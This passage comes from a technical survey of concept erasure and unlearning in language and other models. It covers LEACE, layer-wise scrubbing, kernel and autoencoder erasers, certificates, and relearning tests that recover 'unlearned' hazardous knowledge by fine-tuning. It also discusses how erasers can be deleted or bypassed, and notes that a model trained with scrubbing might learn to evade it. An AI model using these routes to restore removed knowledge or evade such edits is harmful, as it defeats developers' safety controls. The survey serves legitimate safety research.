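Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. LEACE changed the representations less than INLP did, and it ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE, which achieved nearly the same result.

They also measured how the edit affected a classifier that predicts professions. For each profession, they compared the share of women in that profession whom the classifier labelled correctly with the same share for men, then took the root mean square of the differences across professions.

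| | Original | After LEACE | After LEACE, classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Gender gap in correct labels | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

The correlation between a profession's gender gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But refitting the classifier on the edited representations reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though gender was still linearly guarded. This is consistent with the theorem, because the erasure equalizes the average representations of all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men within one profession.

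### Scrubbing every layer

After a concept is erased from one layer, later layers may compute it again. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer, in order. It fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, feeds the edited activations to the second layer, and repeats this through the last layer. Erasers fitted on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

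Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to test how much language models rely on parts of speech. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that deletes the covariance directions without adjusting for correlations between features. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
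|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated the effect by damaging other features. LEACE may also exaggerate it, though to a lesser degree. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that ignores context, and the loss of grammatical information alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. Erasing random directions is also a weak control, because a few random directions in a space of thousands contain little of what the model uses. Belrose and colleagues want tests on much narrower concepts, and a hazard category would be one.

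Scrubbing adds operations to the network without changing the original weights, so anyone who downloads a published model can delete the erasers. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that developers can merge affine edits into a model's weight matrices. That would make the edits harder to undo, but the theorem still wouldn't cover an attacker who retrains the weights.

### Equal means, readable labels

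Suppose a representation is a single number and there are two equally common classes. The number is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Because the means are equal, the number's covariance with the label is zero, so LEACE doesn't change it.

A reader can still guess the label from the absolute value of x. The two densities cross at |x| ≈ 1.57, and values further out are more likely to come from the wide class. Guessing the wide class for those values and the narrow class for the rest is right for 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide class, or about 74% overall.

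A linear reader can also beat chance. The rule "wide class if x is above 1.57" is right for 94% of the narrow class and 30% of the wide class, or about 62% overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so its loss is a step function, which isn't convex. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, which is convex, so on this data it would learn a slope of zero and score 50%.

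The accuracy can be much higher than 62%. For one class, let x be −1 in 99% of cases and +99 in the rest, and for the other class, flip the signs. Both means are 0, so LEACE again changes nothing, but the sign of x gives the right class 99% of the time. An auditor therefore can't certify accuracy from equal means or from a logistic regression probe that scores 50%.

The distinction also matters for fairness. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to every linear predictor having the same average score in each group, but decisions based on those scores can still accept the groups at different rates. In the first example, a classifier that accepted everyone with x above 1.57 would accept 30% of the wide group and 6% of the narrow one.

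*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines a version of guardedness based on accuracy. If two groups are the same size and no linear classifier can tell them apart with accuracy more than ε above 50%, then the acceptance rates of any linear yes-or-no classifier differ between the groups by at most 2ε. LEACE doesn't provide this guarantee.

### Leaks through a classifier's predictions

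Developers often erase a concept from a model's last layer and then train a linear classifier on the result, expecting its predictions to contain no information about the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that this expectation is correct when both the concept and the prediction are binary, for simplified classifiers that output one of two probabilities. It can be wrong when there are more than two possible predictions.

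Their counterexample has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. We can put one class at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. But a four-way softmax classifier whose weight vectors point towards the four corners predicts every point's quadrant correctly, and a second linear classifier can then predict the class perfectly from the quadrant alone. This works because picking the highest of four scores is a nonlinear step, even though each classifier computes linear scores.

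To test whether this is possible with real data, they used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. They then trained two linear classifiers together so that the second could recover as much information about gender as possible from the first one's predictions. When the first had four to eight possible outputs, the second recovered almost all of the gender information. This is a worst case, because the first classifier was trained to leak gender. In the binary experiments, classifiers trained only to predict professions leaked much less than those trained to leak it.

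The result matters for language models because their last layer is a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the softmax may let this layer recover an erased concept, which some researchers had assumed was impossible because the layer is linear.

### From the fitting sample to new data

LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it. A linear probe trained and tested on that data must therefore score at chance, whatever the representation contains, so this popular check provides no evidence about new inputs. On new data the means differ slightly, because LEACE removes an estimated direction instead of the true one.

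He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate the size of this error. Suppose the representation has d coordinates, the fitting sample has n examples, and a share p of them have the concept. If the original difference between the classes was large, the squared distance that remains between their means, measured in whitened coordinates, is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

They report leakage as AUROC, the chance that a reader's score ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For balanced, normally distributed classes with d = 4,096, a linear reader who knew the leftover direction would get an AUROC of about 0.82 with n = 10,000 examples and about 0.54 with a million. A real attacker would do worse, because they would have to estimate the leftover direction from their own data.

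He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with four image models. On the fitting data, the linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of other people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. The formula gives about 0.55 for a balanced attribute with that many photographs. Neural attackers averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

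An auditor can still certify approximate linear guardedness, which she can't do for mutual information. A convex function never dips below its tangent, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss at the best constant is −Cov(X, Z). For any linear probe with weights w, it follows that

improvement over the best constant ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖Cov(X, Z)‖ nats

Because the covariance depends only on averages, an auditor can estimate it with a known margin of error, even in thousands of dimensions, if the representations have limited length. Suppose the class means on fresh data differ by at most 0.1, allowing for error. For a balanced concept, the covariance then has length at most 0.025, so no probe with weights of length 1 can improve its loss by more than 0.025 nats. The certificate has to state the limit on the weights, because larger weights can magnify a tiny difference. It also covers only cross-entropy,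 so the examples with equal means would still pass.

A guarantee of linear erasure holds only for the distribution sampled to fit the eraser. An eraser fitted to English text may not remove the direction that separates hazardous prompts from harmless ones in French.

### Leakage within groups

Even without new data, a concept that is guarded across a whole dataset may be readable in part of it, as Ravfogel and colleagues warned in the INLP paper. For example, gender can be guarded across a set of biographies while a linear classifier still predicts it among the nurses more accurately than always guessing the nurses' majority gender would.

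He and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their main case is a hospital that wants to share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), without revealing which patients had a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. In their 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

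A linear score for pneumothorax might average 1 for images with the condition and 0 for images without it, whether or not there is a tube. Its average would then be 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over the rest, but global guardedness requires these averages to be equal. An eraser can equalize them by destroying the pneumothorax signal. If it keeps that signal, then within at least one diagnosis the average score must differ between images with and without a tube, which makes the tube linearly readable there.

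The study compared LEACE with a variant called TC-LEACE, which equalizes the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. The table gives AUROC on new patients, using an image model trained on chest X-rays. The attackers in the first two rows receive the diagnosis as an input, and their scores count only comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
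|---|---|---|---|
| Tube within diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

LEACE passed two common audits. The linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and an attacker who saw only the erased representations scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis alone. Neither audit revealed the score of 0.771 within diagnoses. An older technique that subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without a tube raised a neural attacker's score within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944.

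However, most of that 0.771 comes from nonlinear reading, and the theorem about conflicting goals concerns only linear readers. To isolate the effect of the conflict, He and colleagues removed the estimation error by fitting the erasers on the same representations that were being released. A linear attacker then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and about 0.5 after TC-LEACE, so the conflict has a modest effect here. A neural attacker still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly related, knowing the second attribute made almost no difference to the attackers.

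For hazardous knowledge, the related attribute could be the topic; for example, most prompts in a hazard category might be about biology. If a developer equalizes the average representations of hazardous and harmless prompts but keeps the linear signal for biology, the two kinds of prompts must still differ linearly within at least one topic group.

### What later layers can read

Neural networks can use nonlinear information. With ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, two units can compute an absolute value as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A single layer can therefore use the difference in spread that LEACE leaves behind. Scrubbing the next layer as well removes only the linear information from the result, so the layer after that can use any nonlinear information that remains.

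Belrose and colleagues reply that networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces, which suggests that nonlinear methods may not be needed. There is a good deal of evidence for linear encoding. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a model trained on Othello moves, where linear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the features for which researchers have found a single direction that also changes the model's behaviour. It suggests that training may favour such directions because networks consist largely of affine steps, which can manipulate these directions with little distortion.

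The same paper concludes that the strong claim, that all features are linear, is "almost certainly false" for language models. The survey's counterexamples include days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. LEACE can fail completely on features arranged this way. Suppose a model placed the twelve months in order, evenly around a circle, and LEACE were used to erase whether a month is odd-numbered or even-numbered. The two groups would have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing, although a month's position would still determine which group it belongs to.

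*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a network represents features linearly from the claim that a linear decoder can access them. It proves that nonlinear decoders can do better than linear ones even when features are represented linearly, so linear representation alone wouldn't make linear probes sufficient.

The GloVe experiments challenge the reply more directly. The researchers labelled words as male-leaning or female-leaning by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", so the concept was linear by construction. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered it with 85% accuracy after INLP and more than 90% after R-LACE, presumably because other features of the words were related to gender in nonlinear ways. The reply is stronger as an argument that an existing model will mostly stop using an erased concept, since its later layers learned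 to use the direction that was removed, but an attacker can train a new classifier on whatever is left.

Further training could weaken even the first argument. Belrose and colleagues suggest training models with scrubbing in place, but acknowledge that the model might learn to evade it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. They also conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear reader from recovering the concept while preserving the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. Kernel and neural erasers are attempts to get closer to blocking nonlinear readers without losing other information.

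## Guarantees against every possible classifier

No classifier can recover an erased concept if the edited representation is statistically independent of it. Independence requires the representation to have the same distribution in every class, which is a stronger condition than linear guardedness, which requires only the same average. Some researchers train nonlinear erasers to reduce a measure of dependence between the representation and the concept. Others restrict the representation so heavily that a modest sample is enough to bound how well any classifier can recover the concept.

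### Measuring dependence with kernels

Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded, continuous function of one has zero covariance with every such function of the other. *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance* (2010) uses this standard result to explain kernel tests. Nobody can check all these functions one at a time, but a kernel allows a large family to be checked at once. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two representations are. It equals the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′), where φ turns a vector into a longer, often infinite, list of features.

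The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared size of the covariance between the features of the representation and the features of the label. For a binary concept, where a share p of the inputs has the label 1, it works out to

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × D²

D² = average k within class 1 + average k within class 0 − 2 × average k between the classes

Here D is the distance between the two classes' average features. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, D is the distance between the class means, and HSIC detects only linear relationships, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out. LEACE makes this distance exactly zero. Characteristic kernels, such as the RBF kernel, have features rich enough that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton,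 2015) showed that an HSIC test with a characteristic kernel on each variable detects any fixed dependence given enough data.

In the earlier example of two classes with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the dot product gives a D² of zero. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the average similarity is 0.577 within the narrow class, 0.229 within the wide class and 0.302 between them, so D² is about 0.20.

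The size of that number means little by itself. Dividing every x by 100 lowers D² to about 0.0000005 but removes no information, because the edit is invertible. Simai and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to prove that mutual information is not a function of HSIC. When they train their own eraser, they scale each representation to length 1 before measuring HSIC, so that the network can't lower its penalty by shrinking the representations.

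### Erasure in one kernel's space

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends R-LACE's game to kernels. The method computes the features φ(x) and deletes one direction so that linear classifiers on the features fail. It then trains a neural network to find ordinary vectors whose features approximately match the edited ones.

After linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender in the tested word and text representations with over 99% accuracy. Kernelized erasure prevented classifiers that used the same kernel from identifying gender, but classifiers with other kernels still could.

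For example, suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one class. In the other, x is 0 half the time and otherwise −√2 or √2 with equal probability. The features of the kernel (1 + xx′)² involve only x and x², whose averages are 0 and 1 in both classes, so erasure in this kernel's space has nothing to remove. But the classes have no values in common, so x determines the label. A classifier using a kernel that includes fourth powers can tell them apart, because the average of x⁴ is 1 in the first class and 2 in the second.

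With a characteristic kernel, equal average features imply that the representation is independent of the class, but only when they are the features of actual vectors. After a direction is removed, the edited features usually don't correspond to any vector, so the classes can have equal averages and still differ in distribution. Akbari and colleagues point out that this kind of erasure protects the edited features against linear classifiers but not nonlinear ones.

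*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) raises a different objection, that some earlier nonlinear erasers learn invertible functions that become only nearly non-invertible during training. An invertible edit removes no information, so any removal by these methods depends on how training turns out.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, measures dependence on the edited representation itself. Write R for the edited representation. The aim is that no kernel function of R should correlate with the concept. This problem has no closed-form solution, so the method repeats two steps:

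1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between R and the concept, while raising the HSIC between R and whatever is worth keeping. That includes the original representation, the network's input in the current round and, if available, the labels for a useful task.
2. Among the kernel functions of R that have zero measured covariance with the concept, find the ones most strongly related to what is worth keeping. Their values become the input for the next round.

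HSIC sums many correlations, and training tends to lose the weak ones. The second step re-expresses the representation to make the weak correlations easier to preserve in the next round.

Akbari and colleagues trained new probes after each round and plotted their highest accuracy on the concept against accuracy on the useful task. When they fine-tuned BERT for the task and gave the erasers the task labels, the best earlier method left concept accuracy 12 points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 13 on DIAL-Sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios, while Obliviator reduced it to roughly chance on all three. Without fine-tuning or task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points.

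The loss in usefulness varied a lot. Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator on unmodified BERT representations of the biographies. Before erasure, profession accuracy was 80.5%. When gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 61% if the eraser had the profession labels and 56% if it didn't.

Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss on representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model when the eraser had the profession labels. They infer that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, not necessarily a link in the world. But in Simai and colleagues' runs on the same model, Obliviator lowered profession accuracy from 84.8% to about 70% at best, which is not a mild loss. Correlation in the data also affects the trade-off, which got worse on DIAL-Sentiment as Akbari and colleagues made race and sentiment more strongly correlated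 in the sample.

The Obliviator paper concludes that its method achieves nonlinear guardedness because it drives HSIC towards zero. But the training minimises an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, and the evidence that accuracy at predicting the erased information falls to chance comes from probes.

### An autoencoder that receives the concept

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) use a simpler design. An encoder computes R from X, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from R and the concept Z. Training minimises

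reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(R, Z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, R doesn't need to contain it.

Their main theorem follows from one equation. If R is independent of Z, then

I(X; R) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z)

This holds because R depends on the concept only through X, so I(X; R) equals the information R contains about X and Z together. That information is the sum of I(Z; R), which is zero, and the information R contains about X once Z is known, which is the right-hand side. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly, H(X | R, Z) is zero, and R keeps as much information about X as any independent representation could. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

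This theorem assumes independence, so it can't show that a trained encoder has erased the concept. It shows that an encoder meeting both conditions has lost nothing else. The paper also proves a version for imperfect reconstruction, but that too concerns only how much other content survives. The paper acknowledges that training "is not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions".

In the paper's own tests, the eraser left some dependence. The permutation test that detected dependence in DIAL-Sentiment also detected it in 13 of 20 subsamples of 5,000 examples from DIAL-Mention. HSIC was at least 84 times lower than for unedited BERT representations, so the eraser had removed most of the dependence that this kernel measures.

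The theorem also assumes that the content worth keeping is independent of the concept, which isn't true of profession and gender. In a simulation, the researchers made one of three hidden features increasingly dependent on the concept. As the dependence grew, the encoder lost more of that feature but kept the other two, and probes for the concept stayed at chance.

On the biographies, the method reduced profession accuracy much less than Obliviator did. With BERT, it kept profession accuracy at about 74% when gender accuracy was about 56%, without using any profession labels. A stronger penalty lowered gender accuracy to 54.7%, one point above the majority rate, and profession accuracy to 72.3%.

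### How much can survive perfect erasure

Since H(X | R, Z) can't be negative, the same equation shows that no perfect erasure can keep more than H(X | Z) bits about X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, study this limit for representations with finitely many possible values, each of which occurs in only one class. The representation then determines the concept, so H(X | Z) equals H(X) − H(Z). Perfectly erasing a balanced binary concept could therefore cost as little as one bit. Anyone who keeps more than the limit leaks at least the excess:

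I(R; Z) ≥ I(X; R) − H(X | Z)

A constant output always erases the concept, but it erases everything else too. The paper proves that an edit can erase the concept and still keep some information whenever the representation has more possible values than the concept. Suppose the edit outputs a random bit that is 1 with probability g(x). The bit hides a concept with m values if the average of g is the same in every class, which is a set of m − 1 linear equations. If x has more than m possible values, these equations have a solution in which g isn't constant, so the bit contains some information about x.

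Reaching the limit is easy when the classes' probabilities match. Suppose x₁ and x₂ belong to one class, x₃ and x₄ belong to the other, and all four are equally common. Merging x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ hides the class and keeps one of the two original bits of information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use such merging when one class's probabilities are a rearrangement of the other's, and state that the limit cannot be reached otherwise.

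That seems too pessimistic, because an edit that uses randomness and extra output values can still reach it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first class but 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. A deterministic edit would have to merge all four values. A random edit could instead use three outputs:

| Input | Output r₁ | Output r₂ | Output r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | always | – | – |
| x₂ | – | 80% | 20% |
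| x₃ | 5/9 | 4/9 | – |
| x₄ | – | – | always |

The outputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both classes, so they are independent of the class. Anyone who knows the class can work out x from the output, so H(X | R, Z) is zero and the edit keeps the full H(X | Z), about 0.73 bits.

These constructions require the exact distribution of each class. For real word and text embeddings, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee of zero information no longer applied. Their method still leaked less information than the alternatives in those experiments.

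A representation can also keep many bits of information and still lose the useful ones. In the chest X-ray data from He and colleagues, pneumothorax was 77 percentage points more common in images with a chest tube than in those without. If a representation were independent of whether a tube was present, any classifier using it would predict pneumothorax equally often in both groups, so its error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 77 percentage points.

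### What a sample can establish

All these theorems concern the true distribution, but an auditor has only a sample. HSIC is much easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information. With a fixed bounded kernel, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, according to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), and doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* (Kalinke and Szabó, 2024) proves that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate.

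An auditor can therefore obtain an upper bound on HSIC. With 5,000 samples from each class and a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, standard inequalities put her estimate of D within about 0.11 of the truth, with 95% confidence. This limits what some nonlinear readers can do. For any scoring function f in the kernel's family,

difference between the classes' average scores ≤ ‖f‖ × D

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that change more sharply. The bound is useful for smooth functions, but a classifier whose answer changes over tiny distances has such a large norm that the bound is vacuous.

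The random table from the discussion of mutual information is an extreme case. If the table has M entries, D² is around 4/M, because the random labels almost cancel out in the averages. For M = 2⁶⁴ that is practically zero, even though the representation determines the label completely. So even a very precise upper bound on HSIC can't rule out a complete leak unless the auditor shows that HSIC is exactly zero.

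Testing whether HSIC is zero is a different problem from estimating it accurately. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that people had confused the two. They show that in fair comparisons, the tests become less able to detect dependence as the number of dimensions rises.

*A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) cites a worst-case limit for any test. If the densities have smoothness β in d dimensions, no test can reliably detect a dependence that shrinks faster than N^(−2β/(d + 4β)) as the number of samples N grows. With β = 2 and d = 512, halving the smallest detectable dependence would take 2¹³⁰ times as many samples.

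### Encoders with only a few outputs

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves that this problem affects any encoder that never gives two inputs the same output. For some distribution of inputs, the representation reveals the attribute completely, but every auditor with a finite sample fails to detect it. A developer can avoid this by designing an encoder with only a few possible outputs, or cells.

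Suppose the encoder sorts every input into one of ten cells and releases only the cell number. The auditor draws 10,000 new labelled samples, and 1,000 fall into each cell. The concept is present in 52% of the samples in five of the cells and 48% in the other five. If she splits a 5% chance of error across the ten cells and both directions, each cell's true rate is within about 4.5 points of the measured rate. The more common label in each cell therefore has a true share of at most about 56.5%.

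A classifier that sees only the cell number can do no better than guess the more common label in that cell, so none can exceed 56.5% accuracy, whatever its architecture or computing power. This holds even if the label is encrypted, because a classifier with the key would still have only ten possible inputs. For a balanced concept, the mutual information is at most 0.012 bits. Samples can't provide this kind of upper bound for an unrestricted representation.

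The auditor can get a tighter bound by counting classifiers. With ten cells, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign a yes or no to each cell. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives a margin of

√(ln(1,024 / 0.05) / 20,000) ≈ 2.2 points

The best rule on her sample is right 52% of the time, so no classifier's true accuracy is above 54.2%.

More cells would preserve more information but weaken the certificate. With 1,000 cells and ten samples in each, the best rule would score about 62% on the sample by luck, even if the concept were absent. The margin would add 19 points, so the auditor could certify only that no classifier using these cells is more than about 81% accurate.

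The certificate holds only if the developer fixes the encoder before the auditor draws the sample, and new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. It also covers only readers who have nothing but the cell number. Someone who also knows a person's profession might guess their gender more accurately.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, turned this idea into a working method for fairness. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their data and gives everyone in the same cell the same representation. Training favours questions that help predict a useful label but leave the protected groups mixed within each cell. On separate data, the method bounds the groups' shares in each cell and combines the results into an upper limit on unfairness. Unfairness here means the difference between two groups in how often a classifier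 answers yes. For any classifier,

unfairness ≤ 2 × (balanced accuracy of the best possible reader) − 1

where balanced accuracy is the average of the reader's accuracy in the two groups.

In one experiment on health records with age as the protected attribute, a neural network trained on the representations had an accuracy of 79.3% and an unfairness of 26.2 points. The certificate guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that no classifier using the representations could exceed 39.1 points of unfairness. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below this limit. However, the certificate is weak evidence of erasure, because a classifier within the limit could still identify the age group with a balanced accuracy of almost 70%.

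FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 points of classifiers' accuracy on the original data, but stronger guarantees reduced accuracy more. When the researchers reused the representations for five new tasks, they kept measured unfairness below either 20 or 5 points. The certified limits on unfairness ranged from 12 to 73 points, and on some tasks FARE was much less accurate than methods without certificates.

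*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose both the tolerance and the confidence level, without restricting the encoder to a few outputs. The guarantee assumes that the auditor has the best possible adversary. In practice, Luo, Wang and colleagues approximate that adversary by training one, so an encrypted label would pass their test.

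### Adding noise

The developer can also keep a continuous representation and add random noise to it. Differential privacy, a widely used standard for releasing data, works on this principle. It guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If this holds for any two inputs to an encoder, no reader can identify a balanced binary concept with accuracy above

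e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 55% for ε = 0.2. Gaussian noise gives a similar guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and no two representations were more than a quarter of σ apart beforehand, no reader can exceed 55%.

These bounds need no samples and make no assumptions about the data. But they apply equally to every balanced yes-or-no attribute, so they also limit classifiers for useful attributes to 55% accuracy.

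Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore use less noise and train the encoder to hide the concept. The noise merely ensures that a leak measured on a sample is close to the true one. If the representations have length at most L before the noise, and the sample contains n₀ and n₁ examples of the two classes, the average error in the measured unfairness is at most

2 exp(L² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The number of coordinates doesn't appear in this formula. With 5,000 examples of each class and L = σ, the average error is at most 9 points. Two representations can then be 2σ apart, so a reader could still identify other attributes with up to 84% accuracy. But the bound grows very quickly as the noise gets weaker. With L = 3σ, keeping the bound at 9 points would take about 30 million samples. Because the formula bounds only the average error, a certificate with a stated confidence would need a further margin.

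Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence that the noise made the representations less useful on their fairness benchmarks. Their guarantee assumes that the reader sees only one noisy copy of each representation. If an attacker could submit the same input 100 times and average the results, the noise would be ten times smaller.

### Applying this to language models

No one seems to have published a certificate for a large language model's activations that holds against every possible classifier. FARE's experiments used health and census records. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. used language model activations, but evaluated them with probes and dependence tests.

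One obstacle is that a language model needs to pass a lot of information from layer to layer, and ten cells can transmit at most 3.3 bits. Simai and colleagues tried a far milder restriction on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing each final-layer state with one rebuilt from 512 numbers. The perplexity of the generated text, which is higher for less plausible text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807, mainly because of imperfect reconstruction, not because the concept was changed. A version with 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in each prompt, reduced perplexity to 10.9.

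Long texts are another obstacle, because a language model computes a representation at every token. If the representation at each of 100 positions can fall into any of ten cells, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Certifying each position separately wouldn't give a guarantee against a classifier that combines information from several positions.

An attacker with a published model's weights could also bypass the restriction by reading the original representation from the layers before the cells or the noise. This kind of certificate therefore protects only representations that a developer releases while keeping the encoder private.

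## Measuring how fast a model relearns

Anyone who downloads a published model can retrain it. Relearning tests cover this case, which tests of frozen representations miss. The auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model (trains it a little further on new text) and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns and how quickly. If the knowledge is gone, the model should need as much text to regain it as a reference model that never had it. If it needs far less, its weights probably still contained some of the knowledge.

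### A ratio and its baseline

The result can take the form of a ratio:

relearning ratio = tokens the unlearned model needs / tokens the reference model needs

Both models train on the same text until they perform as well as the original model did before unlearning. If the information was completely removed, the ratio should be near 1. A ratio of 0.1 means that the unlearned model needed a tenth as much text as the other model.

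Relearning time is the number of training steps a model needs to recover its accuracy on forgotten data. The measure began in computer vision, and Deeb and Roger cite two 2020 papers by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto and a 2023 paper by Tarun and colleagues as early uses. Deeb and Roger's main complaint is that the measure lacks a reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after 40 steps, we can't tell whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it afresh unless we know how long a model without that knowledge would take.

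In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) audit image classifiers that have unlearned one class of object. They freeze everything except the final layer and retrain that layer on randomly generated representations, so no real images can teach the class. Then they test whether the classifier recognises the class in real photographs again. They run the same test on a baseline model retrained without the class, and count only the recovery above that baseline. The class was substantially recoverable after several unlearning methods, but only some of them exceeded the baseline. Features learned from other objects can evidently help to separate a class the network was never trained on.

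Training a reference language model is often impractical, but it can be done at moderate sizes. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their whole family of 6.9-billion-weight models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

### Facts that can't teach each other

Deeb and Roger designed a test that works without a retrained model. They take a set of facts that a developer has tried to make a model unlearn, split it at random, fine-tune the model on one part and test it on the rest. The facts must be independent, so that knowing all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, doesn't help anyone guess the last one. For example, knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.

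Independence stops the training facts from teaching the answers. Let T be the training facts, A the held-out answers and U(θ) the unlearned weights. Someone who has the weights and the training facts has this much information about the answers:

I(T, U(θ); A) = I(T; A) + I(U(θ); A | T)

The first term on the right is zero if the facts are independent, so any accuracy above chance after fine-tuning must come from the second term, the information in the weights. The auditor can therefore fine-tune for as long as she likes without teaching the model the tested facts, which longer training would do in an ordinary relearning test.

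Fine-tuning on T can still bring back A because the developer applied the same unlearning to both. If unlearning mainly reduced the model's tendency to answer questions of this kind, fine-tuning on some of them should restore that tendency for all of them.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They used three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU (a broad exam benchmark), and the 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions that remained after they removed overlaps. From each set, they trained on 628 facts and tested on another 157.

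They compared RMU with gradient difference and with training on random wrong answers, at settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't pass by suppressing only one format. The main measure was

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

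The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This slightly overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80% on four-way questions, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from chance to the original score.

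The need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, fine-tuning still restored high accuracy on the dates, so the model had kept the facts.

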